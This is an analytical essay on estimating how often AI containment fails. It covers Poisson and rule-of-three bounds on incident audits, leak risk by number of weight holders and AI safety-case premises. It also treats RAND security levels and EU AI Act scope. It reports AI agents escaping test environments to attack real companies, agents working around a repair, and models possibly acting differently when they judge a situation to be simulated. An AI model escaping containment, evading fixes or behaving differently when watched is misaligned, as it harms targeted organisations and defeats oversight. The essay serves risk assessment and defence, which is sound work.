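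The average life of 6.9 years is the closest of the three to a true rate. Ablon and Bogart got it by fitting a constant-rate model to 127 exploits, of which 63 relied on flaws that other people had found. That implies one discovery per 6.9 exploit-years, over about 435 exploit-years of exposure. The model fits fairly well. It predicts that half the exploits will be public after 4.8 years and three-quarters after 9.6, compared with 5.1 and 9.5 years in the data. It is less accurate for new exploits, because a quarter became public within 1.5 years and the model predicts two.

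The 13.5 percent is higher than the 5.7 percent partly because the model left out exploits whose status was uncertain or whose flaws had disappeared when programmers rewrote the code. The 5.7 percent counts them in the total, which lowers the share that became public. An owner of newly found flaws should probably expect to lose more than twice the well-known 5.7 percent each year.

### Two rates from Anthropic's audit

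Anthropic found three incidents in the 141,006 evaluation runs it first reviewed, or about one in 47,000. Counting the six runs involved instead of the three incidents would double the rate, but four of those runs attacked the same company.

The audit found only three events, and chance could easily have made that one or six. Under the Poisson distribution, which describes how many independent rare events occur in a given exposure, three observed events are compatible with a true average of 0.62 to 8.77 at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Dividing 141,006 by these averages gives a range from about one in 228,000 to one in 16,000. The rate is therefore uncertain by a factor of 14, even if the audit missed no events.

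In the wider scan, Anthropic found four incidents in roughly 481 million transcripts, or about one in 120 million. That rate is about 2,500 times lower than the first review's, mainly because Anthropic had added hundreds of millions of transcripts, many from unrelated work.

Neither figure is the chance that a model will attack a real system when the internet is open. That calculation requires the number of runs with an open connection, which Anthropic has not published. If 2,000 of the 141,006 runs had one, the six that led to an attack would be 0.3 percent of them, but if only 20 did, the rate would be 30 percent. A developer needs this rate to judge how risky an accidentally open connection is, and the audit is compatible with almost any value.

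### One fault behind several incidents

The Poisson range assumes that the incidents were independent. Anthropic's incidents were not, because the same contractor had built all the exercises and left the connection open. If we count the contractor's fault as a single failure, the range widens to between about one in 5.6 million runs and one in 25,000.

The failure rate for this kind of fault should also be measured per environment, not per run, because a contractor sets up an environment once and a developer may then use it thousands of times. If ten contractors each set up one environment and one of the ten was faulty, the failure rate would be 10 percent, however many runs each environment hosted.

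Predictions also depend on whether incidents share a cause. If Anthropic's three incidents were independent, another 141,006 runs under the same conditions would have a 95 percent chance of producing at least one more. If instead each fault causes three incidents, the average number of incidents would be the same, but the chance of having any would fall to 63 percent. Failures that share a cause come in clusters with longer gaps between them, so a period without incidents is weaker evidence of safety than it would be if failures were independent.

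### When nothing has gone wrong

When there have been no failures, dividing failures by exposure gives a rate of zero, which is rarely believable. A common remedy is the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, it puts the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reading about operations with no complications, provided there were more than 30 patients.

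The rule of three follows from the formula for at least one failure. If the chance of failure per trial is p, the chance of n clean trials is about exp(−pn), which falls to 5 percent when pn reaches 3. A failure rate above 3/n would therefore produce n clean trials less than 5 percent of the time. A developer that sees no escapes in 1,000 runs can rule out rates above about one in 333 with 95 percent confidence. Ruling out rates above one in a million would take three million clean runs.

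The same calculation can give a yearly rate. OpenAI has kept GPT-3's weights closed for more than six years without a known leak. Dividing three by six gives an upper limit of 0.5 leaks a year, or a 39 percent chance of at least one leak in a given year. The true risk may be far lower, but six years of data on one model is too little to show that.

The rule deliberately gives a pessimistic limit, which causes problems when people treat it as a best estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the pessimism compounds when people combine several such limits. For example, multiplying the upper limits for two independent barriers gives a result more pessimistic than the 95 percent limit for the pair.

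A Bayesian estimate avoids this by starting with a prior, a statement of what the estimator believed before seeing the data. One convenient kind of prior treats that belief as if it were earlier data: a failures in b units of exposure. The expected rate is then:

(a + new failures) ÷ (b + new exposure)

Suppose a developer has just completed 1,000 clean runs:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Rule of three | At most 1 in 333 |
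| Bayesian, all rates equally likely beforehand | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Bayesian, a common alternative (the Jeffreys prior) | About 1 in 2,000 |
| Bayesian, prior equivalent to 5 failures in 500 earlier runs | 1 in 300 |

The two middle rows both use priors meant to express no particular opinion, yet one estimate is twice the other. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such priors can lead to conflicting conclusions when no event has occurred. It argues that estimators should put everything they know into the prior, because it is "better to be candid than conservative". But this works only if the earlier evidence is relevant. In the bottom row, the five earlier failures largely determine the estimate, so it is only as good as the judgement that those runs resembled the new ones.

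Even a few failures make the choice of prior less important. With three incidents in 141,006 runs, the same two uninformed priors give estimated failure rates of about one in 35,000 and one in 40,000.

### How little failure-free testing can prove

Engineers faced this problem decades before AI agents existed. Safety requirements for passenger aircraft called for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined whether anyone could demonstrate such reliability before a system went into use.

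They considered the best possible news from a test, which is that nothing failed. For an observer with no prior belief, they derived the chance that software which has already run for a time t₀ without failure will run for a further time t:

P(no failure during t) = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the chance is one half, so a system that has worked for 1,000 hours has only an even chance of working for another 1,000. To reach even odds of a billion further hours without failure, engineers would have to test the software for a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years. By the same formula, an observer who knew only that GPT-3 had gone six years without leaking would give it a one-in-seven chance of leaking in the next year.

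A strong prior belief can make up for limited testing, but the conclusion then rests mostly on that belief. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a system that must have even odds of running for a million hours without failing, and a tester who has time for only 1,000. The tester essentially has to believe before starting that the system meets the requirement. A good record on earlier projects provides only limited reassurance. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer with no prior opinion should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), so ten successes out of ten still leave a one-in-12 chance of failure.

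Finding and fixing faults also brings diminishing returns. In one military-style command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, testers increased the total testing time nearly twelvefold, but the average time between failures rose less than fourfold. Testing tends to find the most frequent faults early and leave the rare ones. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

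A repair can add a new fault, so a clean record from before the repair is only partial evidence that the repaired software is reliable. Engineers have to run it for a long time to gain confidence in it. Agents got around OpenAI's repair of its package server about a day after evaluations resumed.

All these calculations assume that the test resembles real use. Littlewood and Strigini warned that software can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another, and that nobody knew how to convert a failure rate from one setting to another. AI models may also behave differently when they classify their situation as a simulation.

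Computing has since become much cheaper, so testers can simulate far more hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that they thought their earlier argument still held. They said that when tests are very large, the main doubt is whether the test equipment and the method of deciding what counts as a failure can be trusted, rather than whether there were enough trials. The reliability that anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the available evidence, so a small program with one function may justify a much stronger claim than a large network. Littlewood and Strigini rejected the common reading of their work as setting one fixed limit on demonstrable reliability.

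Their point about test equipment applies to Anthropic's wider scan. The scan covered 481 million transcripts, so the accuracy of the automated search matters far more than the number of trials.

### Failures that nobody found

The detection share is the fraction of actual failures that a search or the public record has found. Dividing the observed rate by this share gives a corrected rate:

Corrected rate = observed rate ÷ detection share

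If Anthropic's first search found half of the incidents in the 141,006 runs, the true rate was about one in 23,500 instead of one in 47,000. If it found a tenth, the rate was one in 4,700.

The detection share is usually hard to measure. The best method is to plant known failures in the records and count how many the search finds. The four known incidents gave Anthropic's wider scan a natural test of this kind, but a search that missed half of all incidents would still find all four about 6 percent of the time. The test therefore makes a very poor search unlikely but can't rule out a mediocre one, even if we generously assume that unknown incidents are as easy to spot as the known ones.

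Software theft is harder to detect. None of the exploit developers and researchers whom Ablon and Bogart interviewed believed that any of their exploits had become known through a customer's operation or a leak. But they did not know when or how their customers used the exploits, so they would have had trouble noticing if one had.

With no known failures, the correction applies to the upper limit, which becomes 3 ÷ (exposure × detection share). Suppose only one in five thefts of a leading model's weights ever became public. GPT-3's six years without a known theft would then be compatible with up to 2.5 thefts a year, so they would be almost no evidence of how often theft happens.

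### How the risk grows with the number of holders

A restricted file is more likely to leak the more holders it has. If each of N holders independently has a yearly chance q of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − (1 − q)^N. The table uses an invented value of 0.5 percent for q.

| Holders | Chance of a leak within one year | Within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
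| 10 | 4.9% | 22% |
| 100 | 39% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | Almost 100% |

At this rate, a leak within a year becomes more likely than not at 139 holders, even though each is 99.5 percent reliable. The file may therefore leak even if its owner vets each applicant carefully and is right about nearly all of them.

LLaMA leaked sooner than even the bottom row would suggest. With 1,000 holders and a 0.5 percent yearly chance each, the chance of a leak within seven days is only about 9 percent. Meta may have approved many more people by then, or each may have been much more likely to leak than 0.5 percent a year. Meta could also have been unlucky, and one leak is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

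Holders differ, and a few careless ones can account for most of the risk. Suppose a file has 1,000 holders, of whom 990 each have a 0.1 percent yearly chance of leaking it and ten each have a 40 percent chance. The average chance per holder is about 0.5 percent, and at least one leak within the year is almost certain. Removing the ten careless holders would lower the chance of a leak to 63 percent, while removing ten of the others would make almost no difference.

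### Grimes's model of how secrets fail

Real estimates of how often people give away secrets are scarce. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, made one in order to test whether large conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, could stay hidden. His model gives the chance L that a secret has come out after t years if N people know it and each has a yearly chance p of exposing it, deliberately or by accident:

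L = 1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

Grimes estimated p from three real secrets that insiders had exposed. He assumed that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and solved for p.

| Secret | People, at most | Years until exposure | Yearly chance per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, an NSA surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million |
| The Tuskegee study, which left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million |
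| Unsound forensic evidence at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Grimes used the lowest of these figures to calculate that no more than 1,257 people could keep a secret for ten years with less than a 5 percent chance of exposure. For a century, the limit was 125 people. But the result depends heavily on which case p comes from. The chance that 1,000 people would expose a secret within ten years is 4 percent with the PRISM figure and 89 percent with the FBI figure.

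The paper also contained a mathematical error. When the number of people who know a secret falls over time, the original method applies the current number to the whole period. In one of Grimes's examples, 5,000 people know a secret and their number halves every ten years. The calculated chance that the secret has come out rises to 12 percent after 14 years and then falls, which is impossible because an exposed secret stays exposed. A critique in the online magazine Little Atoms pointed this out, though its author thought the error had little effect on the conclusions.

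Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced the formula with one that adds up the risk year by year. In the same example, the corrected chance keeps rising towards about 30 percent. Grimes's later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, uses the corrected version. The handling editor had argued in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) that the original analysis was conservative and its conclusions should therefore stand. A critic replied that if a major error leaves the conclusion unchanged, readers should question the method.

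The corrected model still has another weakness. The expression in square brackets is the probability that at least one person talks in a year, which cannot exceed one, but the model uses it as the average number of leaks per year. The model therefore can't give more than a 63 percent chance of exposure in the first year, even with a million unreliable people. For the 1,000 holders in the earlier table, it gives 63 percent instead of 99.3 percent. The two methods agree closely when the yearly risk is small, so the error matters mainly for large or careless groups.

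Selection bias is the most serious problem in applying the model to software. All three secrets came out, and Grimes had no sample of secrets that people had kept. He concedes that this could make p too high, but thinks that overestimating how many people knew each secret more than compensates. For PRISM he counted every NSA employee, although far fewer would have known about the programme. The two errors push p in opposite directions, but nobody knows how large either one is, so there is no good reason to think they cancel out.

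Grimes also counted only leaks that exposed a secret to the public. Williams sold Trenchant's exploits to a broker for two and a half years before the FBI warned the company, and the secret would count as safe under the model throughout that time. The model's structure is useful for thinking about how risk grows with the number of holders, but Grimes's values of p should not be used in an estimate for hacking tools or model weights.

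### When the calculation itself may be wrong

A developer might combine several safeguards and calculate that the chance of a disastrous escape is one in a million. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that such a number gives only the chance of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

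P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the claimed risk is one in a million, there is a 1 percent chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and the risk would be 10 percent if it did. Then:

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

The risk is about one in 1,000, a thousand times the developer's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw in the argument. Improving the safeguards until the claimed risk was one in a billion would barely change that, but checking the argument until the chance of a flaw fell to 0.1 percent would cut the risk to about one in 10,000.

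Ord and colleagues divide possible flaws into three kinds: an inadequate background theory, a model that leaves out something important, and a mistake in the calculations. Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight because the designers' model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The designers were experts who knew the stakes and understood the underlying physics.

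Flaws also seem common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite research estimating that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction, so the true share of flawed papers is probably higher. But these figures come mostly from medicine and biology, and may be a poor guide to engineering arguments.

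Their main example is the safety of particle colliders. Before a collider in New York state began operating, physicists put the chance that it would create a particle capable of destroying the Earth at less than two in a billion per year. Their argument took about 30 steps. If each step had only a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of a flaw somewhere in the argument would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the claimed risk. Five years after the collider began running, two other researchers found a gap in the reasoning. The Earth's survival was weaker evidence of safety than the physicists had assumed, because nobody would have been alive to observe its destruction. The researchers corrected the argument and still found that the risk was tiny.

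*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes the same point about courts judging such experiments. It describes a talk in which a physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a disaster at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Any human argument has a far greater chance of containing an error, so such a figure gives a court little help.

A risk estimate that is already close to zero has far more room to be too low than too high. Ord and colleagues make this point in reply to the objection that a flaw could just as easily mean the true risk is lower than the estimate, which they accept for ordinary risks. They also argue that the remaining risk may be small enough to accept, given what is at stake, even though every argument might be flawed. This is their answer to the objection that no amount of work could ever show that anything is safe.

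The weakest part of the method is the estimate of the risk if the argument fails, which is often little more than a guess. In the worked example, changing it from 10 percent to 1 percent lowers the answer from one in 1,000 to about one in 10,000. The method is therefore better at showing that a tiny risk estimate is unjustified than at supplying the right one. A developer can improve the estimate by collecting evidence about what happens when a safeguard fails, for instance by testing how an agent behaves once a connection is open.

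A second, independent argument for safety can also greatly reduce the risk. If each of two arguments has a 1 percent chance of a serious flaw, and the 10 percent risk arises only when both fail, the total falls from one in 1,000 to roughly one in 90,000. But independence is hard to achieve. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote different versions of the same program so that one version could compensate for errors in another. Combining the versions improved reliability much less than it would have if they had failed independently, partly because the teams made similar errors and partly because some inputs were difficult for every version. Arguments for containment can also share a weakness. One might rely on an agent having no internet connection and another on staff noticing unusual traffic, but if both depend on the same contractor's description of the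 network, one mistake in that description could defeat them both.

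## What AI safety cases assume about boundaries, and how far the record counts against them

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). A safety case covers a system "for a given application in a given operating environment". A nuclear plant's environment seldom changes unnoticed, but an AI model's can change within hours if someone copies the weights or leaves a test machine connected to the internet.

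Safety arguments for AI models usually depend on four premises about boundaries:

- The weights stay on the developer's servers.
- The safeguards stay attached to the model.
- Users are who they claim to be.
- Tests are sealed.

### Weights stay on the developer's servers

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general framework for arguing that an AI system will not cause a catastrophe. Developers following it have to justify their "deployment assumptions", such as the security of the weights, before they analyse how the AI behaves. In the framework's sample case, one of the main goals is that all weights remain on the laboratory's servers. As evidence that outsiders will not steal them, the paper suggests an audit in which independent testers attack the developer's security.

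How the theft of a model affects a safety case depends on the kind of argument the developer has made. In a control argument, the developer claims that monitoring and other restrictions prevent the system from causing a catastrophe. This argument fails completely after a theft, because the restrictions stay with the developer. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the system could do great harm but reliably behaves as intended. A thief can undermine this argument by retraining the model.

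An inability argument is a claim that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on an unmonitored server. It should still apply if the system is stolen, but it covers only a stated period of deployment. A stolen copy can be used after that period ends, and people may later build tools that make it more capable.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) presents an inability argument about cyberattacks, meant to hold "even absent any safeguards". For familiar kinds of attack, the argument needs no boundary, because its evidence is the model's poor performance on hacking tests. Nobody can test for kinds of attack that do not exist yet, so for those the developer promises to watch for new threats and take the system offline if necessary.

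Goemans and colleagues point out that a developer cannot take an openly released model offline, and the same is true of a stolen copy of a closed model. After a theft, their safety case template would still support its conclusion about familiar attacks but not about new ones.

### Safeguards stay attached to the model

In their 2025 example of a safety case for misuse, Clymer and colleagues simulated every safeguard suddenly failing, as if someone had published a way past them all. With their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the acceptable threshold. The hypothetical developer promises to correct a dangerous deployment within one month of identifying the problem, so the risk would stay acceptable if the developer noticed the failure within about two months.

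The safety case holds only because the developer can restrict access to the model as a last resort. The developer loses that option if the weights are stolen, so the simulation covers a method of evading safeguards but not the theft of the weights.

Developers also remove safeguards on purpose. Anthropic gives some outside testers and early partners models with reduced cyber safeguards, and it is building controls to stop its own employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. A safety case that relies on the public product's filters doesn't show that these uses are safe.

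### Users are who they claim to be

The 2025 misuse case treats identity checks as a way of delaying attackers. One group of paid testers tries to get past the safeguards, and the developer adds time to their scores whenever it would have banned them. A separate group measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account. If the checks are weaker than this group found, the developer has underestimated the risk, but with enough margin the top claim may still hold.

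That is a sensible way to handle a boundary that everyone expects to leak. However, the case covers only novices with less than $30,000 to spend, not organisations like those that Anthropic accused of running 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

The premise matters much more when a developer offers a dangerous ability only to approved users. The 2024 framework gives the example of assuming that companies allowed to retrain a model will follow the terms of service. If they don't, a safety case for restricted release has little other support. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the unauthorised group that reportedly used Claude Mythos Preview gained access on the day the model's limited release began.

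### Tests are sealed

The cyber template relies on capture-the-flag exercises, the same type of test from which agents reached real systems in 2026. It covers whether the tests are realistic and whether testers got the best performance out of the model, but it makes no claim that the tests are contained. Goemans and colleagues wrote the template for deployment decisions, which are made after the tests.

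An unsealed test can cause harm that the safety case does not cover. It can also produce misleading evidence. A model may look more capable than it is if it finds answers online, or less capable if its target has gone offline. If an agent breaks into a real company, that is strong evidence against the claim that it is incapable of serious attacks.

Anthropic's recent risk documents have a similar gap. The company described its monitoring of internal coding agents in April 2026 and gave more detail in its August *Risk Report*, but later admitted that its containment work had overlooked evaluations. Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, told Axios that "the environment itself becomes the vulnerability" when safety testing depends entirely on the test environment (*Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking*).

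### Who might steal the weights

A developer's claim that its model weights are secure means little unless it says which attackers they are secure against. Developers can specify this using the terms in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a developer's weights and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each one, from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced states. It also defines five security levels.

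In her talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart explains that level 1 stops amateurs, level 3 stops organised criminals and malicious insiders, and level 5 is for developers that a state has made a priority target. She estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts them at roughly level 3. Both estimates come from outsiders, because laboratories do not publish their levels.

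Level 5 had no accepted standard until May 2026, when Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first version of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They describe level 5 as security that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations by the world's most capable attackers.

These estimates undercut one premise of the 2025 misuse case, that no outsider seems both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. At level 3, a capable state could probably steal the weights and then remove the safeguards. Anthropic has said that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, so some states are probably motivated. The premise might still be good enough for a case about novices, since a state that stole a model would have little reason to share it with them. But novices would get the model if the state's copy leaked, as the NSA's tools did.

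Developers' frameworks are usually less specific about attackers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists weight security among the components shared by 12 companies' policies. In its framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Microsoft promises encrypted weights, several layers of controls "in case some controls fail", and outside testers "where appropriate". The evaluation scored Microsoft's containment measures at 49 percent.

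A security level describes which attackers a developer should be able to stop, not how often theft will happen, and it covers only the boundary around the model weights. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* notes that the company's chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the RAND report. Irregular also built the test environments with the open internet connection, so expertise in protecting weights evidently does not guarantee that test environments are sealed.

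Securing a model's weights also does not protect the knowledge needed to build a similar model. In a later study, RAND found 44 ways to attack a developer's "algorithmic insights", which are harder to protect than weights because many people and systems hold parts of them.

### One argument with and without a certain boundary

Clymer and colleagues' 2024 framework lets developers attach a probability to each claim and combine the probabilities. Its example of an acceptable limit is a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe during the deployment period.

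Suppose a developer wants to deploy a model for one year. Its tests indicate that monitoring and filters keep the chance of catastrophe to 0.05 percent as long as the weights stay inside the containment boundary. This figure and those below are invented. If the developer treats the boundary as certain to hold, the risk is half the limit and the safety case passes.

Now suppose there is a 2 percent chance that someone steals the weights during the year, and a 10 percent chance that a stolen copy leads to catastrophe:

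Risk = (0.98 × 0.0005) + (0.02 × 0.10) ≈ 0.0025

The risk is now about 0.25 percent, two and a half times the limit. Theft accounts for four-fifths of that, so even perfect filters would leave a risk of about 0.2 percent, which is still twice the limit.

The case would pass again if the developer could get the chance of theft below about 0.5 percent. By the rule of three, showing that from a clean record alone would take 600 model-years without a theft, and every theft would have to be detected. GPT-3's six years are 1 percent of that. The case would also pass if the developer could show that a stolen copy had less than about a 2.5 percent chance of leading to catastrophe. That is also difficult, but the developer can at least study it now by testing the model without its safeguards.

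In this example, multiplying the chances that each claim is true gives a 97.95 percent chance that the weights are not stolen and nothing else goes wrong. Treating the other 2.05 percent as the risk of catastrophe would overstate the danger about eightfold, because it would count every theft as a catastrophe.

Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative limit for their template because they thought a number would suggest more rigour than the field could deliver. That objection is fair, because nobody knows whether 2 percent is right. But a developer who leaves out the chance of theft in effect sets it at zero, which is harder to defend. Goemans and colleagues themselves suggest that later versions attach probabilities to claims.

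### Presuming that the model will get out

A developer could avoid estimating the chance of escape by assuming it will happen and showing that the harm would still be acceptable. Inability arguments already work this way for the risks they cover. The 2025 misuse case mentions a related argument, that society has become resilient enough to withstand misuse, but leaves it out of scope. On test environments, Robert Costello of the technology company Merlin Group told Axios that leading developers should design systems "that assume human error".

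None of these sources proposes presuming escape in every safety case, but there is a good argument for doing so. An owner cannot reverse a leak and may not know about it, and only a case that presumes escape remains valid after an unnoticed theft. The risk also accumulates, so a 2 percent yearly chance of theft becomes 18 percent over ten years.

The main objection to this rule is that the most capable models could not pass it. Anthropic could hardly have argued that a public copy of Mythos Preview would be harmless, given the model's skill at finding software flaws, so perhaps the company should not have trained it. Some supporters of the rule would accept that conclusion. Opponents can reply that a restricted model is useful because it gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers have the same ability.

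A less demanding version would assume that the model escapes eventually, not immediately. A developer might argue that its security can hold for 18 months, and that a leak after that would do little harm because better models or defences would exist by then. This is much easier to support than a claim of permanent containment, but it is also riskier, because thieves have most reason to steal a model when it is new.

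Few developers currently test their models for public release, even when they plan to publish the weights. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 model families with weights published since the start of 2025. Only one family met all four testing criteria the paper proposed, and most met none. Assuming that a closed model will escape would therefore require its developer to run tests that most developers of open models skip.

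### Trusting boundaries that someone has checked

Others think the record mainly shows that containment fails when nobody checks it. Aviv Nahum, the head of Above Security, told Axios that the 2026 incidents were "preventable security mistakes". Anthropic's response follows the same logic. It requires checks before each test and has added a monitor that blocks suspicious actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person.

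Much of the evidence fits. None of the four developers is known to have checked Irregular's open connection before the incidents, and the CIA did not monitor the network that held its hacking tools. By contrast, the Xerox PARC worms never wrote to a disk, because their builders had left out the code to do so. Physical separation kept the Morris worm out of classified systems, and the barrier around AISI's internal systems held in 2026.

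Checking also finds a lot of faults. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and reviewed the environments. It flagged more than 10 percent of them for problems including broken tasks, opportunities to cheat and misconfiguration. Many of these problems were unrelated to containment, but the result suggests that many defects can build up even in environments a company already monitors.

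Layers help for the same reason. If two barriers each fail independently in 2 percent of years, both fail in 0.04 percent. If a fifth of the first barrier's failures also disable the second, both fail in 0.4 percent of years, which is ten times as often but still only a fifth as often as a single barrier.

However, some carefully built boundaries have failed too. OpenAI called its test environment "highly isolated" before agents broke out of it. Attackers escaped Chrome's sandbox in at least three of five recent years, although few pieces of software get more scrutiny. Trenchant kept its exploits on a network with no internet connection, but an insider took them.

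Hindsight can also bias the theory, since people can call any boundary "unverified" once it has failed. To test the theory fairly, developers would have to record which boundaries they had verified before any failed, then compare failures among verified and unverified boundaries. No such comparison seems to exist. Verification also depends on someone acting on the results, and Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false alarms.

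Verification clearly deserves credit as protection against mistakes like Irregular's, but much less as protection against a state, or against an agent that can find flaws the testers do not know about.

### Which earlier cases resemble AI

Both positions use the historical record as a reference class, meaning a set of cases taken to resemble the one being judged. That record may be a poor guide to AI, and critics could object to it for two opposite reasons.

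One objection is that Stuxnet is weak evidence about whether a model will leak, because worms are built to spread and model weights are not. Nevo and colleagues' framework supports this distinction by treating theft as a contest between an attacker and a defender, in which the file itself does nothing, though they do not use it to argue about base rates. Weight files are also large, and Anthropic has set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

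That is a good reason to leave out the worms, but many of the other failures involved files that did nothing by themselves. People stole the CIA's and Trenchant's tools, and others shared LLaMA.

The worrying objection is that AI agents look for ways out, which most older software did not do. Anthropic writes that cyber evaluations reward persistence and creativity in probing the surroundings, and that testers run them many thousands of times. It now sees a risk of its own models "hacking out of Anthropic systems". Even recent evidence about AI can soon understate the risk. In March 2024, Clymer and colleagues thought language models were very likely incapable of anything close to removing their own weights from a developer's servers. Just over two years later, agents broke out of OpenAI's test environment, though they are not known to have taken any weights.

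But people who attack browsers also search for ways out, so the older record includes determined opponents. In the Irregular tests, the agents had no barrier to defeat, so their skill at escaping was not the cause.

The two objections concern different boundaries, so it makes more sense to choose a reference class for each premise than to use a single one for AI as a whole.

| Premise | Closest earlier cases | How AI differs |
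|---|---|---|
| Weights stay put | Stolen hacking tools, leaked weights | Larger files, but a greater prize for states |
| Safeguards stay attached | Mirai's list of addresses to avoid, which a later programmer changed | Refusals are learned, not written as a list, but anyone with the weights can still remove them |
| Users are who they claim to be | Pirated copies of Cobalt Strike, fraudulent Claude accounts | The developer can see accounts and close them |
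| Tests are sealed | Attacks on browser sandboxes, the 2026 incidents | Agents make more attempts, and newer models are better at it |

These classes help rule out a failure rate of zero and show which kind of failure to prepare for, but none of them provides a rate that a developer could copy into a safety case.

### Whether EU law covers models in testing

The European Commission is asking developers for evidence about some of these premises. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for the most advanced models, with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's yearly sales. Just before that date, The Next Web reported that the unit responsible had 36 people.

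Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that had hacked outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, did not name the companies, but said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. She said one question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

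On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. As of early December 2026, then, the Commission had announced no formal proceedings and no finding against either company.

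It may lack the authority to act, because both companies' incidents happened during testing. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market or into service, and the European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page describes the exemption similarly. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, reproduced in Springlex's *Preamble Recitals*, also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

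The argument that the EU AI Act covers the incidents is based on the duty to manage risk. Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. The code of practice that accompanies the Act extends this duty to a model's whole life, including development before release. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies that sign must decide whether the risks are acceptable before they continue developing a model. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

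*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), written some months before the incidents, examines the related question of whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reads the testing exemption as ending when a company puts a model to use, even if only its own staff use it. A separate exemption would still cover models built and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo calls the question of whether the Act covers internal models open, and warns against confusing it with the duties that apply to covered models before their public release.

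The answer may therefore differ from one incident to the next. The exemption fits best where the model was an early version or a research model that the company had not released or put into use, and worst where the company was testing a model already on sale, because that testing no longer came before release. If the duty before release applies only to models that later go on sale, a company's obligations during a test would depend on a decision it had not yet made. That would be an odd way to regulate containment, since an agent's attack affects the people whose systems it targets equally whether or not the company later sells the model.

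### What a case could report instead

Whatever the law requires, a developer could replace "the environment is sealed" or "the weights are secure" with three kinds of evidence.

A safety case could state who checked the boundary, when and how they checked it, and what faults they found. The checker should not be the company that built the environment. For model weights, the developer could name the security level it has reached and the attackers it does not expect to stop. Details that would help an attacker could go to an auditor instead of the public.

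Such evidence goes out of date. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* notes that other industries maintain a safety case from the start of development until they retire the system. In their 2024 framework, Clymer and colleagues recommend that auditors keep checking whether a case still holds and withdraw approval if it doesn't. Any change to a test environment's configuration should trigger a new check.

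A developer can measure **time to detect** by staging escapes without warning the staff on duty and recording how long they take to notice and stop them. The result matters only relative to how quickly harm could occur. The 2025 misuse safety case, with its example settings, leaves about two months for detection. OpenAI's 55 days would barely fit within that limit, and Anthropic's seven months and the CIA's year would exceed it.

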